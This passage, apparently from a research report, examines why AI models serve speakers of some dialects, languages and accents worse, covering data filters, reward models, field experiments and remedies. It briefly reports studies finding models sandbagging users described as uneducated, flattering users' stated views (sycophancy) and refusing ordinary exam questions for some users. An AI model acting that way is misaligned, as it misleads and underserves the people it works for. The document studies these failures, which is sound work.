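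The dialect classifier was trained on tweets, and on long web pages it may pick out song lyrics and slang more readily than an essay by a black writer. It labeled only 0.07% of the surviving pages as African American English. The removal rates therefore cover only text the classifier labeled as African American English, not all text by African American writers.

Quality classifiers raise a different problem, because someone has to choose the examples of good writing. The developers of GPT-3 used books, Wikipedia and pages recommended by Reddit users. Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt this kind of filter for *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) and ran it on American high-school newspapers. It gave higher scores to papers from larger schools and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. The scores did not match other plausible measures of quality, such as a news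 source's factual reliability or a book's literary prizes.

A clumsy school newspaper article about a rural bus service still contains information about the bus and shows how people there ask about it. That makes it useful for teaching a model to help people, even if newspapers at richer schools are better written, which may be partly true.

In *AboutMe* (2024), Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues studied whose writing data filters remove. They gathered 10.3 million web pages on which site owners described themselves, extracted the owners' interests, occupations and locations, and applied ten quality and language filters. Some of the quality filters in effect selected pages by topic. The language filters sometimes failed to recognise English from particular parts of the world, so a Nigerian shopkeeper's English page, for example, could be removed before its quality was assessed.

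Toxicity classifiers learn the judgements of the people who labelled their training examples. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues found that classifiers trained on common datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets by African Americans offensive as other tweets. Raters reminded of a tweet's likely dialect were less likely to call it offensive. Much of the problem apparently came from raters mistaking ordinary usage for abuse, which better instructions can reduce.

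These studies all measured which text filters remove, but none trained one assistant with the filter and another without it to compare how well each served the affected writers. Filtering also has benefits. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), an earlier project led by Shayne Longpre, trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters and found a trade-off between performance on standard tests and the risk of toxic output. Quality filters improved the test results even though they left less text to train on. An unfiltered model would probably serve Marie worse. Developers still have to work out whether a filter could remove the spam without removing so much of one group's writing.

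### What post-training rewards

After pretraining, a developer typically shows people two answers to the same request and asks which is better. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two answers, the usual formula for the probability that a person prefers A is:

P(A preferred) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

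The developer then trains the assistant to produce answers with high scores, so a small, consistent error in the reward model can influence every later answer. Suppose answer A deserves a score 0.4 higher than answer B, meaning 60% of people would choose A. If the reward model subtracts 0.6 because A is in African American English, B scores 0.2 higher, the predicted share who would choose A drops to 45%, and training pushes the assistant towards the worse answer.

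The raters' own tastes only partly determine their ratings. Ziems and colleagues point out that project managers and clients often choose which values the raters apply. A rater in Nairobi who follows an American company's style guide may mark down an answer that her neighbours would find polite.

Mire, Aysola and colleagues tested reward models in *Rejected Dialects* (2025). They compared pairs of texts with similar meanings, one in what they call white mainstream English and the other in African American English. Some pairs came from machine translation and others from human writers. On average, the reward models' scores matched human preferences about 4% less often for texts in African American English. The models also tended to give these texts lower scores, and they gave higher scores to replies in mainstream English even when the user had written in African American English.

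The drop in agreement is the clearest evidence of worse service. If a reward model picks the better answer 75% of the time for one group and 71% for another, its correct judgements outnumber its wrong ones by 50 percentage points for the first group and 42 for the second. The assistant then gets a noisier training signal about how to help the second group. The preference for replies in mainstream English is harder to judge, because many speakers of a dialect don't want a company's chatbot to imitate it, and an assistant can understand a dialect fully without answering in it.

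In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) compared models before and after post-training. In one test, models read transcripts of a word-guessing game played by speakers of American, Indian and Nigerian English and had to work out which word a player was describing. Post-training improved the results for all three varieties, but American English gained most, so the gap grew. Whether the tuned models count as better therefore depends on whether they are judged by their results for the worst-served group or by equality between groups.

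The same study found that post-training improved performance in several languages other than English, which is evidence against treating it as harmful to minorities in general. But when one reward model, Starling 7B, scored possible answers to the question of where the speaker was from, it gave higher scores to English-speaking Western countries than to countries in the Middle East and Africa. The question has no correct answer, so the scores reflect associations the model picked up in training. They don't show that an assistant trained with this reward model would give an Iranian worse advice.

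### Worse answers for users described as uneducated

Before the biography experiments with Claude 3 Opus, Perez, Ringer and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published a similar test in 2022. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* included it among many others. The researchers introduced the user as either very educated or very uneducated, then asked questions about common misconceptions. Large models gave less accurate answers to the user described as uneducated. The researchers called this sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability, although the test measured only accuracy and couldn't show whether the models did this deliberately.

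Several explanations are possible, and they point to different stages of training.

A pretrained model continues text plausibly. People who talk to each other on the web often have similar beliefs, so after an introduction from someone with little schooling, a misconception may be a more likely continuation than a correct answer. If this explanation is right, the fault exists before post-training begins.

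Raters may also have taught this behavior. People tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so a model rewarded for approval could learn to predict what each user believes. The same paper found this tendency, known as sycophancy, on questions about politics and philosophy, where the largest models usually repeated the view suggested by the user's introduction.

The evidence in the paper favours the first explanation, at least for sycophancy. Models with no training on human preferences repeated users' views about as much as models with a great deal of it. Post-training did not remove the behaviour, and the researchers add that it may have rewarded it. It is less certain that the same explanation applies to users described as uneducated, since agreeing with a stated opinion differs somewhat from guessing that someone holds a false belief.

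Refusals probably come from later training. A purely pretrained model has little reason to decline an exam question, while developers deliberately teach assistants to decline some requests. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that such training may encourage a model to withhold answers from people it might misinform. That would fit Claude 3 Opus's refusals. But GPT-4 had also been through extensive post-training and hardly ever refused anyone, so the details of each company's training must matter.

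A crude description may also have led the model to play a role, as in the biography experiments. An investigator can check this by replacing "very uneducated" with a plain fact, such as the age at which the user left school. If the drop in accuracy remains, caricature isn't the main cause.

### Changing one stage at a time

A developer that finds a 15-point gap between English and Creole can discover where it comes from by rebuilding the model with a single change and keeping everything else the same. Because a full-sized model is expensive, it would normally do this with small ones and then confirm the most promising result at a larger scale. Some useful checks need no training at all, and anyone with an open-weight model can run them:

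1. Test the pretrained version and the finished assistant on the same questions. Multiple-choice questions work best, because a pretrained model follows instructions poorly but does assign a probability to each option. If the gap appears only in the finished assistant, the cause is in post-training.
2. Cut the English questions into as many tokens as the Creole ones, for instance by feeding "tax" to the model as "t", "a" and "x". If English accuracy falls from 90% to 88%, small pieces can explain roughly 2 of the 15 points. This may overstate the effect, since the model has had less practice with English in that form.
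3. Run the developer's filters, if it has published them, on pages by known writers from each group and compare how much survives.

The remaining experiments require training. To test the tokenizer, the developer builds a new one from a sample with more Creole and trains a new model on the same documents. If it kept the number of tokens the same instead, the new tokenizer would also let in more text. To test a filter, the developer trains three models: one with the filter, one without it, and one on data from which it has removed pages at random, taking as many from each group as the filter did. Comparing the filtered and random versions shows whether the filter removed especially useful pages or simply too many. To test the ratings, the developer tunes two copies of one pretrained model on the same requests, one with the original ratings and the other with ratings by fluent Creole speakers.

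Suppose the results look like this:

| Version of the model | Gap between English and Creole |
|---|---|
| Original | 15 points |
| New tokenizer only | 12 points |
| New filter only | 13 points |
| New ratings only | 10 points |
| All three changes | 6 points |

The three changes removed 3, 2 and 5 points separately, or 10 in total, but only 9 when combined, so some questions must have benefited from more than one change. In other cases, combining changes could remove more than the sum, as when new ratings help only after the model has seen enough Creole to produce a good answer for raters to choose. Three stages give eight combinations, and a developer that can train all eight can calculate a Shapley value for each stage, as Cao and colleagues did for languages. The remaining 6 points would come from something else, such as the small amount of Creole text in existence or questions that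 leave out necessary facts.

Differences of this size can easily arise by chance. With 200 questions and an accuracy of 75%, a measured score has a standard error of about 3 points, and two models trained on identical data from different random starting points will also differ a little. The developer needs a few thousand questions and at least two or three training runs of each version before it can trust a difference of 2 points.

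Outside investigators can't run most of these tests on a commercial assistant, because the company controls the tokenizer, filters and ratings and usually publishes little about the filters or ratings. They can use the company's bills to compare token counts for equivalent requests, and they can vary the information about the user that the model receives. Otherwise, they can only show that a gap exists and ask the company which stages it has tested.

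## When worse answers cost people money, health or opportunities

A test can show that an assistant gives Creole speakers more wrong answers, but the test alone doesn't show that anyone lost money. For Marie to lose her $800, four things have to be true:

- She has access to the assistant and uses it.
- She relies on its answer.
- She can't easily check the answer, so the mistake survives until she files.
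- Something of value depends on it, in this case her tax bill.

Experiments have shown that an assistant's help can leave people better or worse off, and audits have shown that some groups get worse help. Hardly anyone has measured both the quality of the help and its effects in the same people.

### Calculating a group's loss

The four conditions can go into a formula for the average loss per member of a group:

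loss = *u* × *e* × *r* × (1 − *c*) × *V*

Here *u* is the proportion of the group who ask the assistant, and *e* is the proportion of its answers that are wrong. *r* is the proportion of people with a wrong answer who rely on it, and *c* is the proportion of those relying on it who catch the mistake in time. *V* is the value at stake. The table applies the formula to invented figures for 1,000 English speakers and 1,000 Creole speakers, all of whom qualify as head of household.

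| | English speakers | Creole speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the assistant (*u*) | 40% | 40% |
| Wrong answers (*e*) | 10% | 25% |
| Rely on a wrong answer (*r*) | 70% | 70% |
| Catch the mistake (*c*) | 50% | 20% |
| People who overpay | 14 | 56 |
| Total loss at $800 each | $11,200 | $44,800 |

Creole speakers get two and a half times as many wrong answers as English speakers but lose four times as much money, because they have fewer ways to check the answers. If the developer cut the error rate for Creole speakers to 10%, the same as for English speakers, they would still lose $17,920, which is 60% more than English speakers lose.

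The hardest figures to obtain are how often users rely on a model's answers and how often they check them. A developer's logs end when the user closes the conversation, so they don't record whether she checked the answer with a relative before filing a form.

### Competing for scarce places

When people compete for jobs or scholarships, a small difference in help can move places from one group to another. Suppose 2,000 equally able people apply for 100 scholarships, half from group A and half from group B. Both groups prepare with an assistant, and its help raises A's scores by 0.2 standard deviations more than B's. (The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average.) This is a small advantage, since an average applicant from A now outscores about 58% of group B. If scores follow a bell curve, the cutoff *k*, in standard deviations above B's average, satisfies:

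1,000 × [1 − Φ(*k* − 0.2)] + 1,000 × [1 − Φ(*k*)] = 100

Φ(*x*) is the proportion of a bell curve that lies below *x*. The cutoff comes to about 1.75, and about 60 scholarships go to A and 40 to B. With equally good help each group would have won 50. The fewer the places, the more the same advantage matters:

| Places | Group A's share | Group B's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 54% | 46% |
| 100 | 60% | 40% |
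| 10 | 64% | 36% |

The split is the same if the assistant helps both groups, for example by 0.5 standard deviations for A and 0.3 for B. Members of B are then better prepared than before but still lose places. Their success rate of 4%, against 6% for A, would fail the four-fifths test, even though the people awarding the scholarships treated every application alike. The effect shrinks when fewer people use the assistant. If it helps A by 0.2 standard deviations and B not at all, and only half of A uses it, the split is about 56 to 44.

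The example assumes that better help wins places, and there is good evidence that it can. In *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (2023), Van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton describe an experiment with nearly half a million jobseekers on an online labour market. Jobseekers who got help from a writing program were 8% more likely to be hired. The experiment compared help with no help, so it didn't measure what happens when one group gets worse help than another.

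### Business advice in Kenya

Nicholas Otis and colleagues ran a field experiment with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs for *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*. Half, chosen at random, got WhatsApp access to GPT-4, which was instructed to act as a Kenyan business adviser. The others got a standard business guide. The researchers then tracked revenues and profits. A cheap assistant might have been expected to help, because human advisers in emerging markets are scarce and often too expensive for small businesses, as *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East explains.

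On average, the AI assistant made no detectable difference to how the entrepreneurs' businesses performed. Entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse because of it, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. The two effects differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations.

Unequal answers do not seem to have caused this, since both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice but chose to follow different parts of it. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that relying on an assistant can cost people money, and that the losses fall on those who are worse at telling good advice from bad. It is not evidence that the assistant gave one group worse answers. A group that gets worse answers and is also worse at judging them would presumably lose more, but the experiment did not test that.

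The struggling entrepreneurs would have done better with the guide, which also weakens the argument that even a badly served user must be better off with an assistant than without one.

### Medical advice that changes with typos and tone

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, tested whether the way a patient writes changes the treatment a language model recommends. They altered patients' messages in nine ways without changing the medical facts, such as adding typos or extra white space, making the language uncertain or dramatic, and removing or swapping references to gender. They then compared a model's recommendations for the original and altered messages. The study covered more than 6,700 clinical scenarios, according to Medical Economics.

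In *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, Zewe reports for MIT that changes to patients' messages, such as typos and extra spaces, made the models' recommendations less accurate. The changes also made the models 7% to 9% more likely to advise patients to manage their condition at home. The typos and extra spaces represented patients who write little English or seldom use computers, so these patients might not get an appointment that someone else with the same symptoms would.

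No patient received the advice, so the experiment put nobody's health at risk. Staying at home is the right advice for many complaints, so the drop in accuracy is better evidence of harm than the shift towards recommending home care.

Users can also introduce errors. Live Science describes a study in *Nature Medicine* in which members of the public decided what to do in medical scenarios, such as whether to see a doctor or go to an emergency room. People with a chatbot did no better than people who used ordinary methods such as web search. Some didn't ask the right questions, and many of the chatbots' answers mixed good recommendations with poor ones. The models, which dated from 2024, named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases on their own, but people using them did so in about a third.

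Users' losses are hard to predict from a model's test scores. If most of the benefit of a model's accuracy is lost when people use it, a 10-point accuracy gap between groups could produce a smaller gap in their decisions. The gap in decisions could also be larger than 10 points if the people who get worse answers also have more difficulty describing their symptoms.

### Voting information in English and Spanish

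Missing a deadline can keep someone from voting. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a report for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six models about elections in ten American states. For each state they wrote fifteen questions a voter might ask and five that contained a false or misleading claim. They asked each question in English and Spanish with web search switched on, and collected 2,400 responses in June 2026. Seven analysts graded the answers to the ordinary questions against official sources.

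Overall, 71% of the English answers to ordinary questions were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of the Spanish ones.

| Model | Accurate and complete in English | Drop in Spanish, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | More than 20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64% | 24 |
| Muse Spark | 61% | 23 |

A voter choosing an assistant by its English results might pick Gemini, which was almost as good as GPT-5.5 in English but lost about three times as many points in Spanish.

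About 64% of the overall drop came from answers that were accurate but incomplete. The analysts counted an answer as incomplete if a voter who followed it could still have a ballot rejected, miss a deadline or get turned away. Some answers, for example, didn't mention the provisional ballot, which a voter without the right identification can often cast. Outdated or false answers made up 18% of the Spanish responses and 12% of the English ones. When asked whether people could vote by mail, the models gave a full answer 42% of the time in Spanish, compared with 77% in English.

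Spanish speakers were also less likely to get sources they could check the answers against. On the questions with a misleading claim, one in six Spanish responses had no linked source, compared with about 3% of English ones. Spanish responses directed the user to official sources 69% of the time, and English responses 81% of the time.

The test ran each question once, mostly through APIs instead of the apps that voters use. The states also had unusually complicated or recently changed rules, so the error rates are probably higher than they would be nationwide. These limits affect both languages, and they cast more doubt on the accuracy of each figure than on whether there is a gap.

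De la Fuente and colleagues did not measure how many votes were lost. They note that only a small share of American voters knowingly ask chatbots about politics and elections, though about 60% of Americans read AI-generated summaries of search results. Many Spanish speakers can also ask a poll worker or a relative.

An earlier test suggests that the gap is not simply fading as models improve. Before the 2024 election, more than half of the Spanish answers in that test contained incorrect information, against 43% of the English ones, according to Fortune (2024). Proof News' *AI Models Falter Answering Election Questions in Spanish* reports that GPT-4 and Gemini each did about equally well in both languages in that test. The two tests used different questions, and the older one counted a broken link as an inaccuracy, so Gemini may not have become worse in Spanish. Still, the earlier result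 would not have justified assuming that Gemini's gap had closed.

### Which links the studies have shown

None of these studies follows the whole chain from unequal answers to a measured loss.

| Evidence | Did one group get worse answers? | Did people act on the help? | Did the researchers measure a real gain or loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business advice in Kenya | Apparently not | Yes | Yes, in revenues and profits |
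| Writing help for jobseekers | Not tested | Yes | Yes, in hiring |
| Altered patient messages | Yes, by writing style | No | No |
| Decisions with a medical chatbot | Not tested | Yes, in invented scenarios | No |
| Voting information | Yes, by language | No | No |

People who get worse answers probably lose something as a result, since some people act on the answers and the answers affect things of value. But this does not show how much they lose. To measure the loss, researchers could randomly assign Creole-speaking taxpayers to either the existing assistant or one whose answers a bilingual accountant corrects, then compare the returns they file. The researchers would need to correct any harmful mistakes before the deadline.

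### Models that judge people by how they write

When an institution uses a model to judge people, they can get a worse result without ever using the model themselves. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), Hofmann, King and colleagues tested whether dialect alone affects such judgements. They adapted a method from sociolinguistics, in which listeners hear recordings of the same person speaking in two languages or dialects and say what the speaker is like. In their version, the prompt quotes a text in African American English or standard American English, without mentioning race, and the researchers measure the probability the model assigns to different words describing the writer.

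For jobs, the score is the average of this logarithm over the texts:

log [*p*(job | African American English) ÷ *p*(job | standard English)]

A negative score means the model associates the job more with standard English. The average across 84 occupations was −0.046, so the models assigned a typical job a probability about 4% or 5% lower for writers of African American English. This average is small, but it was negative for all five model families. The jobs that the models linked most strongly to standard English, such as professor and economist, mostly require a degree. Those they linked most strongly to African American English included cook, guard and soldier.

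The researchers also gave the models imaginary trials in which the only evidence was a text by the defendant. The models favoured conviction in 68.7% of cases when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the prompt stated that the defendant had committed murder, they favoured a death sentence over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English.

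These percentages suggest that a model could treat dialect as evidence about a person in less extreme settings, such as ranking job applicants. They don't predict real court sentences, because no court decides a case on one tweet. GPT-4, the newest model in the study, gave only positive descriptions when asked openly about African Americans, so a company that tested it with direct questions would have found nothing wrong.

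#### Did dialect cause the difference?

The study's paired tweets come from the collection described earlier, in which paid workers changed the formality and swearing along with the dialect. Harvey and colleagues object that these changes could explain some of the results. They searched for common swear words and found more in the original tweet than in its rewritten version in over 10% of pairs.

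Hofmann and colleagues ran every experiment a second time with 2,000 unpaired tweets in each dialect, none of them rewritten, and the results were broadly the same. Harvey and colleagues suggest that ordinary tweets from the same collection would make a fairer comparison. The second run is only a partial check on the effect of rewriting, though, because unpaired tweets can differ in topic and the published percentages combine the two sets.

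Tests of single features are more convincing. Each of eight features of African American English, such as "finna" for "about to" or a missing "is", triggered the stereotypes to some degree, and texts with more of these features triggered them more strongly. The objection therefore casts more doubt on the exact size of the effect than on its existence.

For a follow-up study that avoided tweets, Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji of Dalhousie University in Canada wrote 260 sets of sentences, each with the same meaning in standard American English, African American English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. They had ten open-weight models assess the writer as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate, using words such as "reliable" and "shady". According to Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026), the Nigerian varieties help to separate race from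 prestige, which earlier comparisons couldn't do. The models associated different dialects with different stereotypes.

In an interview with Smith (2026) in *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, Abdullah says the bias lies in the probabilities a model gives to words, and that ordinary tests of its output won't detect it. A landlord who reads a model's written summary of an applicant might therefore never encounter the bias, but screening software that ranks applicants by the probability the model gives to the word "reliable" would apply it to every applicant.

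#### Accents and recorded speech

Companies use speech recognition to score job interviews, and schools use it for oral reading tests, according to Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025). Doctors and courts use it to turn conversations into notes and transcripts. Newer models process the recording itself, so a speaker's accent can affect their response even when they get every word right.

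A speaker's accent seems to affect these models' advice more than their reviews of job candidates. *VIBE* (2026) measured how much models' responses changed with accent, using recordings of 24 people with different first languages. The average change was 8.25 for advice and 1.97 for candidate reviews, the highest and lowest of five tasks. A changed response isn't necessarily a worse one, but the result is a reason to test spoken advice as carefully as hiring software.

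Two other studies found smaller effects. In *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026), one model's advice scored 0.59 points lower for helpfulness in response to an Eastern European accent than to a southern British one, but the best model's scores varied by only 0.14. The models were about equally polite to everyone, and in a separate comparison no accent did significantly worse than mainstream American English. In *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026), one model answered between 78.75% and 80.5% of questions correctly whether the voice was American, British or Indian. Reversing the order of the answer options made more difference, changing its accuracy by up to 5 points.

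Software that transcribes two groups of speakers equally well can still misjudge one group more often. *False positive bias in AI-powered speech-based cognitive screening for multilingual English speakers* (2026) tested software that looks for signs of cognitive decline in speech. The software transcribed monolingual and multilingual people in Britain about equally well, but it wrongly classified healthy multilingual speakers as impaired more often than healthy monolingual speakers. A false alarm can lead to months of worry and unnecessary appointments.

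### When less skilled people gain most

Some workplace studies point the opposite way from the Kenyan experiment. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. With the assistant, agents solved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and better, while the best agents became slightly faster but their quality fell a little. The assistant also made agents' English more fluent, especially for agents outside the United States.

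*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023) reports an experiment with 453 professionals. Those with access to ChatGPT finished short writing tasks in 40% less time, and graders rated their work 18% higher. Weaker writers gained the most, so the gap between strong and weak writers narrowed.

Feedback may explain much of the difference from the results in Kenya. A support agent deals with a narrow range of problems, and the customer's next message often shows whether a suggestion worked. A shopkeeper who cuts her prices on an AI assistant's advice may not find out for months whether that was a mistake.

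The two workplace studies show that good help can reduce inequality between workers, which makes unequal help more harmful. If beginners gain most from a good assistant, a beginner whose assistant works badly in her language misses the largest gains. Neither study compared groups that got answers of different quality.

Imperfect help can also be worth having when the alternative is no help. Suppose a correct answer gains the user an amount *G*, a wrong one costs her *H*, and the answer is correct with probability *p*. Using the assistant pays on average if:

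*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *H*

If an assistant answers Dana correctly 90% of the time, asking it is worthwhile on average as long as a wrong answer does less than nine times as much harm as a correct one does good. If it answers Marie correctly 75% of the time, the limit is three times. Both can sensibly ask for help with a cover letter, because a poor draft does little harm. A question about combining two medicines might be worth asking for Dana but too risky for Marie. The quality gap therefore leaves Marie with fewer uses for the assistant, even if many remain.

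### Lack of access and poor quality

People who never use an assistant avoid its wrong answers, but they may still fall behind people who use one. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* estimated that 64% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used generative AI in the second half of that year, compared with 28% in the United States. The figure was 24.7% across the Global North, the report's grouping of richer countries, and 14.1% across the Global South. Use has grown since then, and by mid-2026 roughly a quarter of American adults used chatbots every day.

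If assistants answered 90% of questions correctly in the North and 75% in the South, about 222 of every 1,000 working-age people in the North would have an assistant and get a correct answer to a given question, compared with about 106 in the South.

| Change in the South | People per 1,000 with a correct answer |
|---|---|
| None | 106 |
| Same accuracy as the North | 127 |
| Same adoption as the North | 185 |
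| Both | 222 |

With these figures, wider adoption would help far more people than better answers would. But the accuracy rates are invented, and the result would be different for Creole speakers in Miami. Most of them have a phone and a data plan, so the quality of the answers is probably the larger obstacle.

The two causes are also hard to separate, because people may avoid an assistant that serves them badly. In *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (2025), Misra and colleagues at Microsoft found that the share of people using AI was about 20% lower in countries where low-resource languages predominate, after allowing for economic and demographic differences. Poor answers could explain this, but so could menus, advertising and payment systems in the wrong language. Low adoption in a country is therefore weak evidence that its people have no use for an assistant.

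### How badly served users disappear from the data

If people stop using an assistant that works badly for them, the developer collects less data from their group, and the next version may serve the remaining members worse still. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, described this loop with an equation for the number of users in each group:

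users next round = users now × ν(*R*) + *b*

*R* is the model's average error for the group, ν(*R*) is the proportion of users who stay at that level of error, and *b* is the number of newcomers. At the end of each round the developer retrains the model on data from whoever is left.

Suppose 100 of an assistant's 1,000 users belong to one group, and each round the assistant keeps 80% of that group and 90% of everyone else. If nobody new joins, about 33 of the 100 remain after five rounds, along with 531 of the other 900. The group's share of users has fallen from 10% to 5.8%, and it keeps falling towards zero. If 100 people from the group and 900 others join every round, the share stops falling when arrivals equal departures, which happens at 500 users from the group (100 ÷ 0.2) and 9,000 others (900 ÷ 0.1). The group then makes up about 5.3% of users.

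These figures assume that retention stays fixed, but retraining can lower it. In the worked example for the scaling formula, a group with 10,000 training examples had an error rate of 15%, and one with 990,000 had a rate of 6%. If both datasets shrank in the proportions above, the error rates would rise to about 22% and 6.3%. The gap would grow from 9 points to about 16, and more of the smaller group would leave.

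When a model serves one group worse, users in that group may leave, and the model then has less of their data to learn from. This loop can start even when a model is fair. In one simulation by Hashimoto and colleagues, two groups began with 1,000 users each and similar, high accuracy. By chance, one group supplied slightly fewer examples, and the retrained model became less accurate for that group and more accurate for the other. After 500 rounds, the group that had supplied fewer examples had almost no users left.

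A simpler case shows why the balance is unstable. A model must choose one number, and half its users want −1 while half want 1. If the penalty is the square of the distance between the model's number and the one a user wants, the best choice is 0, which serves both groups equally. If one group is slightly larger, the best choice moves towards it. When the proportion of users who stay is e^(−penalty), the other group then loses more members than newcomers can replace, and the model ends up serving one group well and the other badly. If the penalty is the distance itself, the best choice jumps to the larger group's number as soon as that group has any majority.

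People leave different products for different reasons. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) models a user of a speaker-verification system as staying if it recognises her correctly, and a loan applicant as staying if she gets the loan. The paper shows that a group can dwindle even when the developer applies a common fairness rule in every round, because equalising one statistic each round doesn't necessarily keep both groups using the system.

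Applying this loop to chat assistants is an inference. Hashimoto and colleagues established it with mathematics and simulations, and tested it on paid workers using a text-autocomplete program. An assistant learns most of its language from web text, which doesn't shrink when Marie closes her account. Her departure affects only the data a developer takes from users, such as ratings and conversations for post-training. Some badly served people will also stay because they have no better option.

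When users from a poorly served group leave, a developer can wrongly conclude that its assistant has improved, even if it never trains on users' data. Suppose 90% of users in the larger group are satisfied, compared with 60% in the smaller group. If the smaller group's share of users falls from 10% to 5.8%, overall satisfaction rises from 87% to 88%, although the assistant hasn't improved for anyone.

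## Reducing the gap and checking that the repair worked

The right repair for a quality gap depends on its cause. Developers can change the data, the training, or what happens after a user asks a question. Nearly all of these repairs cost money or somewhat reduce quality for other users, and a few have made models worse.

### How much data each group should supply

Suppose a developer can afford 100,000 training examples, and 10% of its users belong to a small group. It might take 10,000 of the examples from that group, to match the group's share of users. Rolf and colleagues showed that this is too few even if the developer cares only about average error, because an extra example reduces a group's error more when the model has trained on few examples from that group.

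The result follows from their scaling formula, in which the part of a group's error that only its own data can reduce is σ²*n*_g^(−*p*). Let γ_g be the group's share of users and α_g its share of the *n* training examples. The average error over all users is then:

average error = sum over groups of γ_g σ² (α_g *n*)^(−*p*) + a part that doesn't depend on the shares

At the best division, moving an example from one group to another can't lower the average, so an extra example must be worth the same in every group. Differentiating the formula gives the value of a slightly larger share:

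γ_g × *p*σ²*n*^(−*p*) × α_g^(−(*p* + 1))

Because the middle factor is the same for every group, α_g^(*p* + 1) must be proportional to γ_g, so α_g is proportional to γ_g^(1/(*p* + 1)). With *p* = 0.5, the exponent is 2/3. Since 0.1^(2/3) ≈ 0.215 and 0.9^(2/3) ≈ 0.932, the small group should supply 0.215 ÷ (0.215 + 0.932) of the data, or about 19%.

The table works this out for σ² = 10, leaving aside errors that no amount of data can remove.

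| Small group's share of the data | Small group's error | Large group's error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (its share of users) | 10.0% | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| 19% (lowest average error) | 7.3% | 3.5% | 3.9% |
| 50% (best worst-group performance) | 4.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% |

Going from 10% to 19% hardly changes the average, but it cuts the small group's error by more than a quarter and raises the large group's by only about 5%.

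The small group's best share of the data depends on the task. With *p* = 0.2, closer to what Rolf and colleagues found for skin lesions, it falls to 14%. It also depends on whether the groups differ in σ². With *p* = 0.5 again, the small group should supply 27% of the data if its σ² is twice the large group's. If its σ² is a quarter of the large group's, it should supply 8%, which is less than its share of users.

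A developer can estimate these values from a small pilot, as Rolf and colleagues did with 2,500 reviews of history books and 2,500 of fantasy. They fitted the formula and chose the mixture it predicted would be best for the worse-served genre. Over ten trials, this gave a lower worst-group error on average than either equal shares or population shares, without raising the overall error. But a single pilot was unreliable, since the recommended share for one genre in a new collection of 40,000 reviews ranged from almost nothing to 82%. Collecting the data in stages and refitting the formula after each one would be safer.

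Some groups gain nothing from a larger share of the training data. Alloula and colleagues cite medical-imaging studies in which accuracy for women stayed flat or fell as the proportion of women's images rose. They also found that the groups that benefit are those the model represents differently. This suggests that, before paying for thousands more requests from each group, a developer can check whether they are likely to help by comparing the model's internal representations of a few hundred.

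### Who has to supply the data

Over-representing a small group in the data requires each of its members to provide more data. In the example above, a 19% share requires about twice as much from each member of the small group as from each member of the large one, and an equal split requires nine times as much.

Rolf and colleagues warn that collecting data on a particular group can subject it to surveillance or bypass its consent. Facial recognition shows both the benefit and the danger of targeted collection. After the 2018 study *Gender Shades* exposed errors in commercial systems, companies collected more data on the affected groups, and often improved the systems' overall accuracy as well. In 2019, however, the New York Daily News reported that contractors seeking images of dark-skinned people for Google had offered homeless people in Atlanta $5 gift cards for scans of their faces.

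The best record of how Creole speakers ask about money is probably their private messages, but few of them would want a company to keep those. A developer can instead pay people to write questions, explain how the text will be used and let them rule out some uses. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, keeps control of the speech recordings its community contributed and licenses them for uses that benefit Māori.

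Another option is to have a model write the text and have speakers only check it. Belay, Nahin and colleagues (2026), in *AFRILANGTUTOR*, point out that about 95% of the world's 7,000 languages have fewer than 100,000 sentences of usable text, but 75% have a dictionary. They collected almost 195,000 dictionary entries in ten African languages, had native speakers correct them, and gave them to Gemini 2.5 Pro as the basis for practice dialogues. This is less work for a community than writing the dialogues. It works only if the model can already write the language fairly well, so it would probably fail for a language like Fongbe.

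### Giving scarce examples more weight

A developer that can't get more data from an underrepresented group can give the group's existing examples more weight in training. In importance weighting, each example's weight is γ_g ÷ α_g, the group's share of users divided by its share of the data. If Creole speakers make up 10% of users but 1% of the data, each Creole example counts ten times and every other example about 0.9 times. Training then minimizes the estimated average error across the real user population. But weighting adds no new information about Creole, and a mislabelled Creole example also counts ten times.

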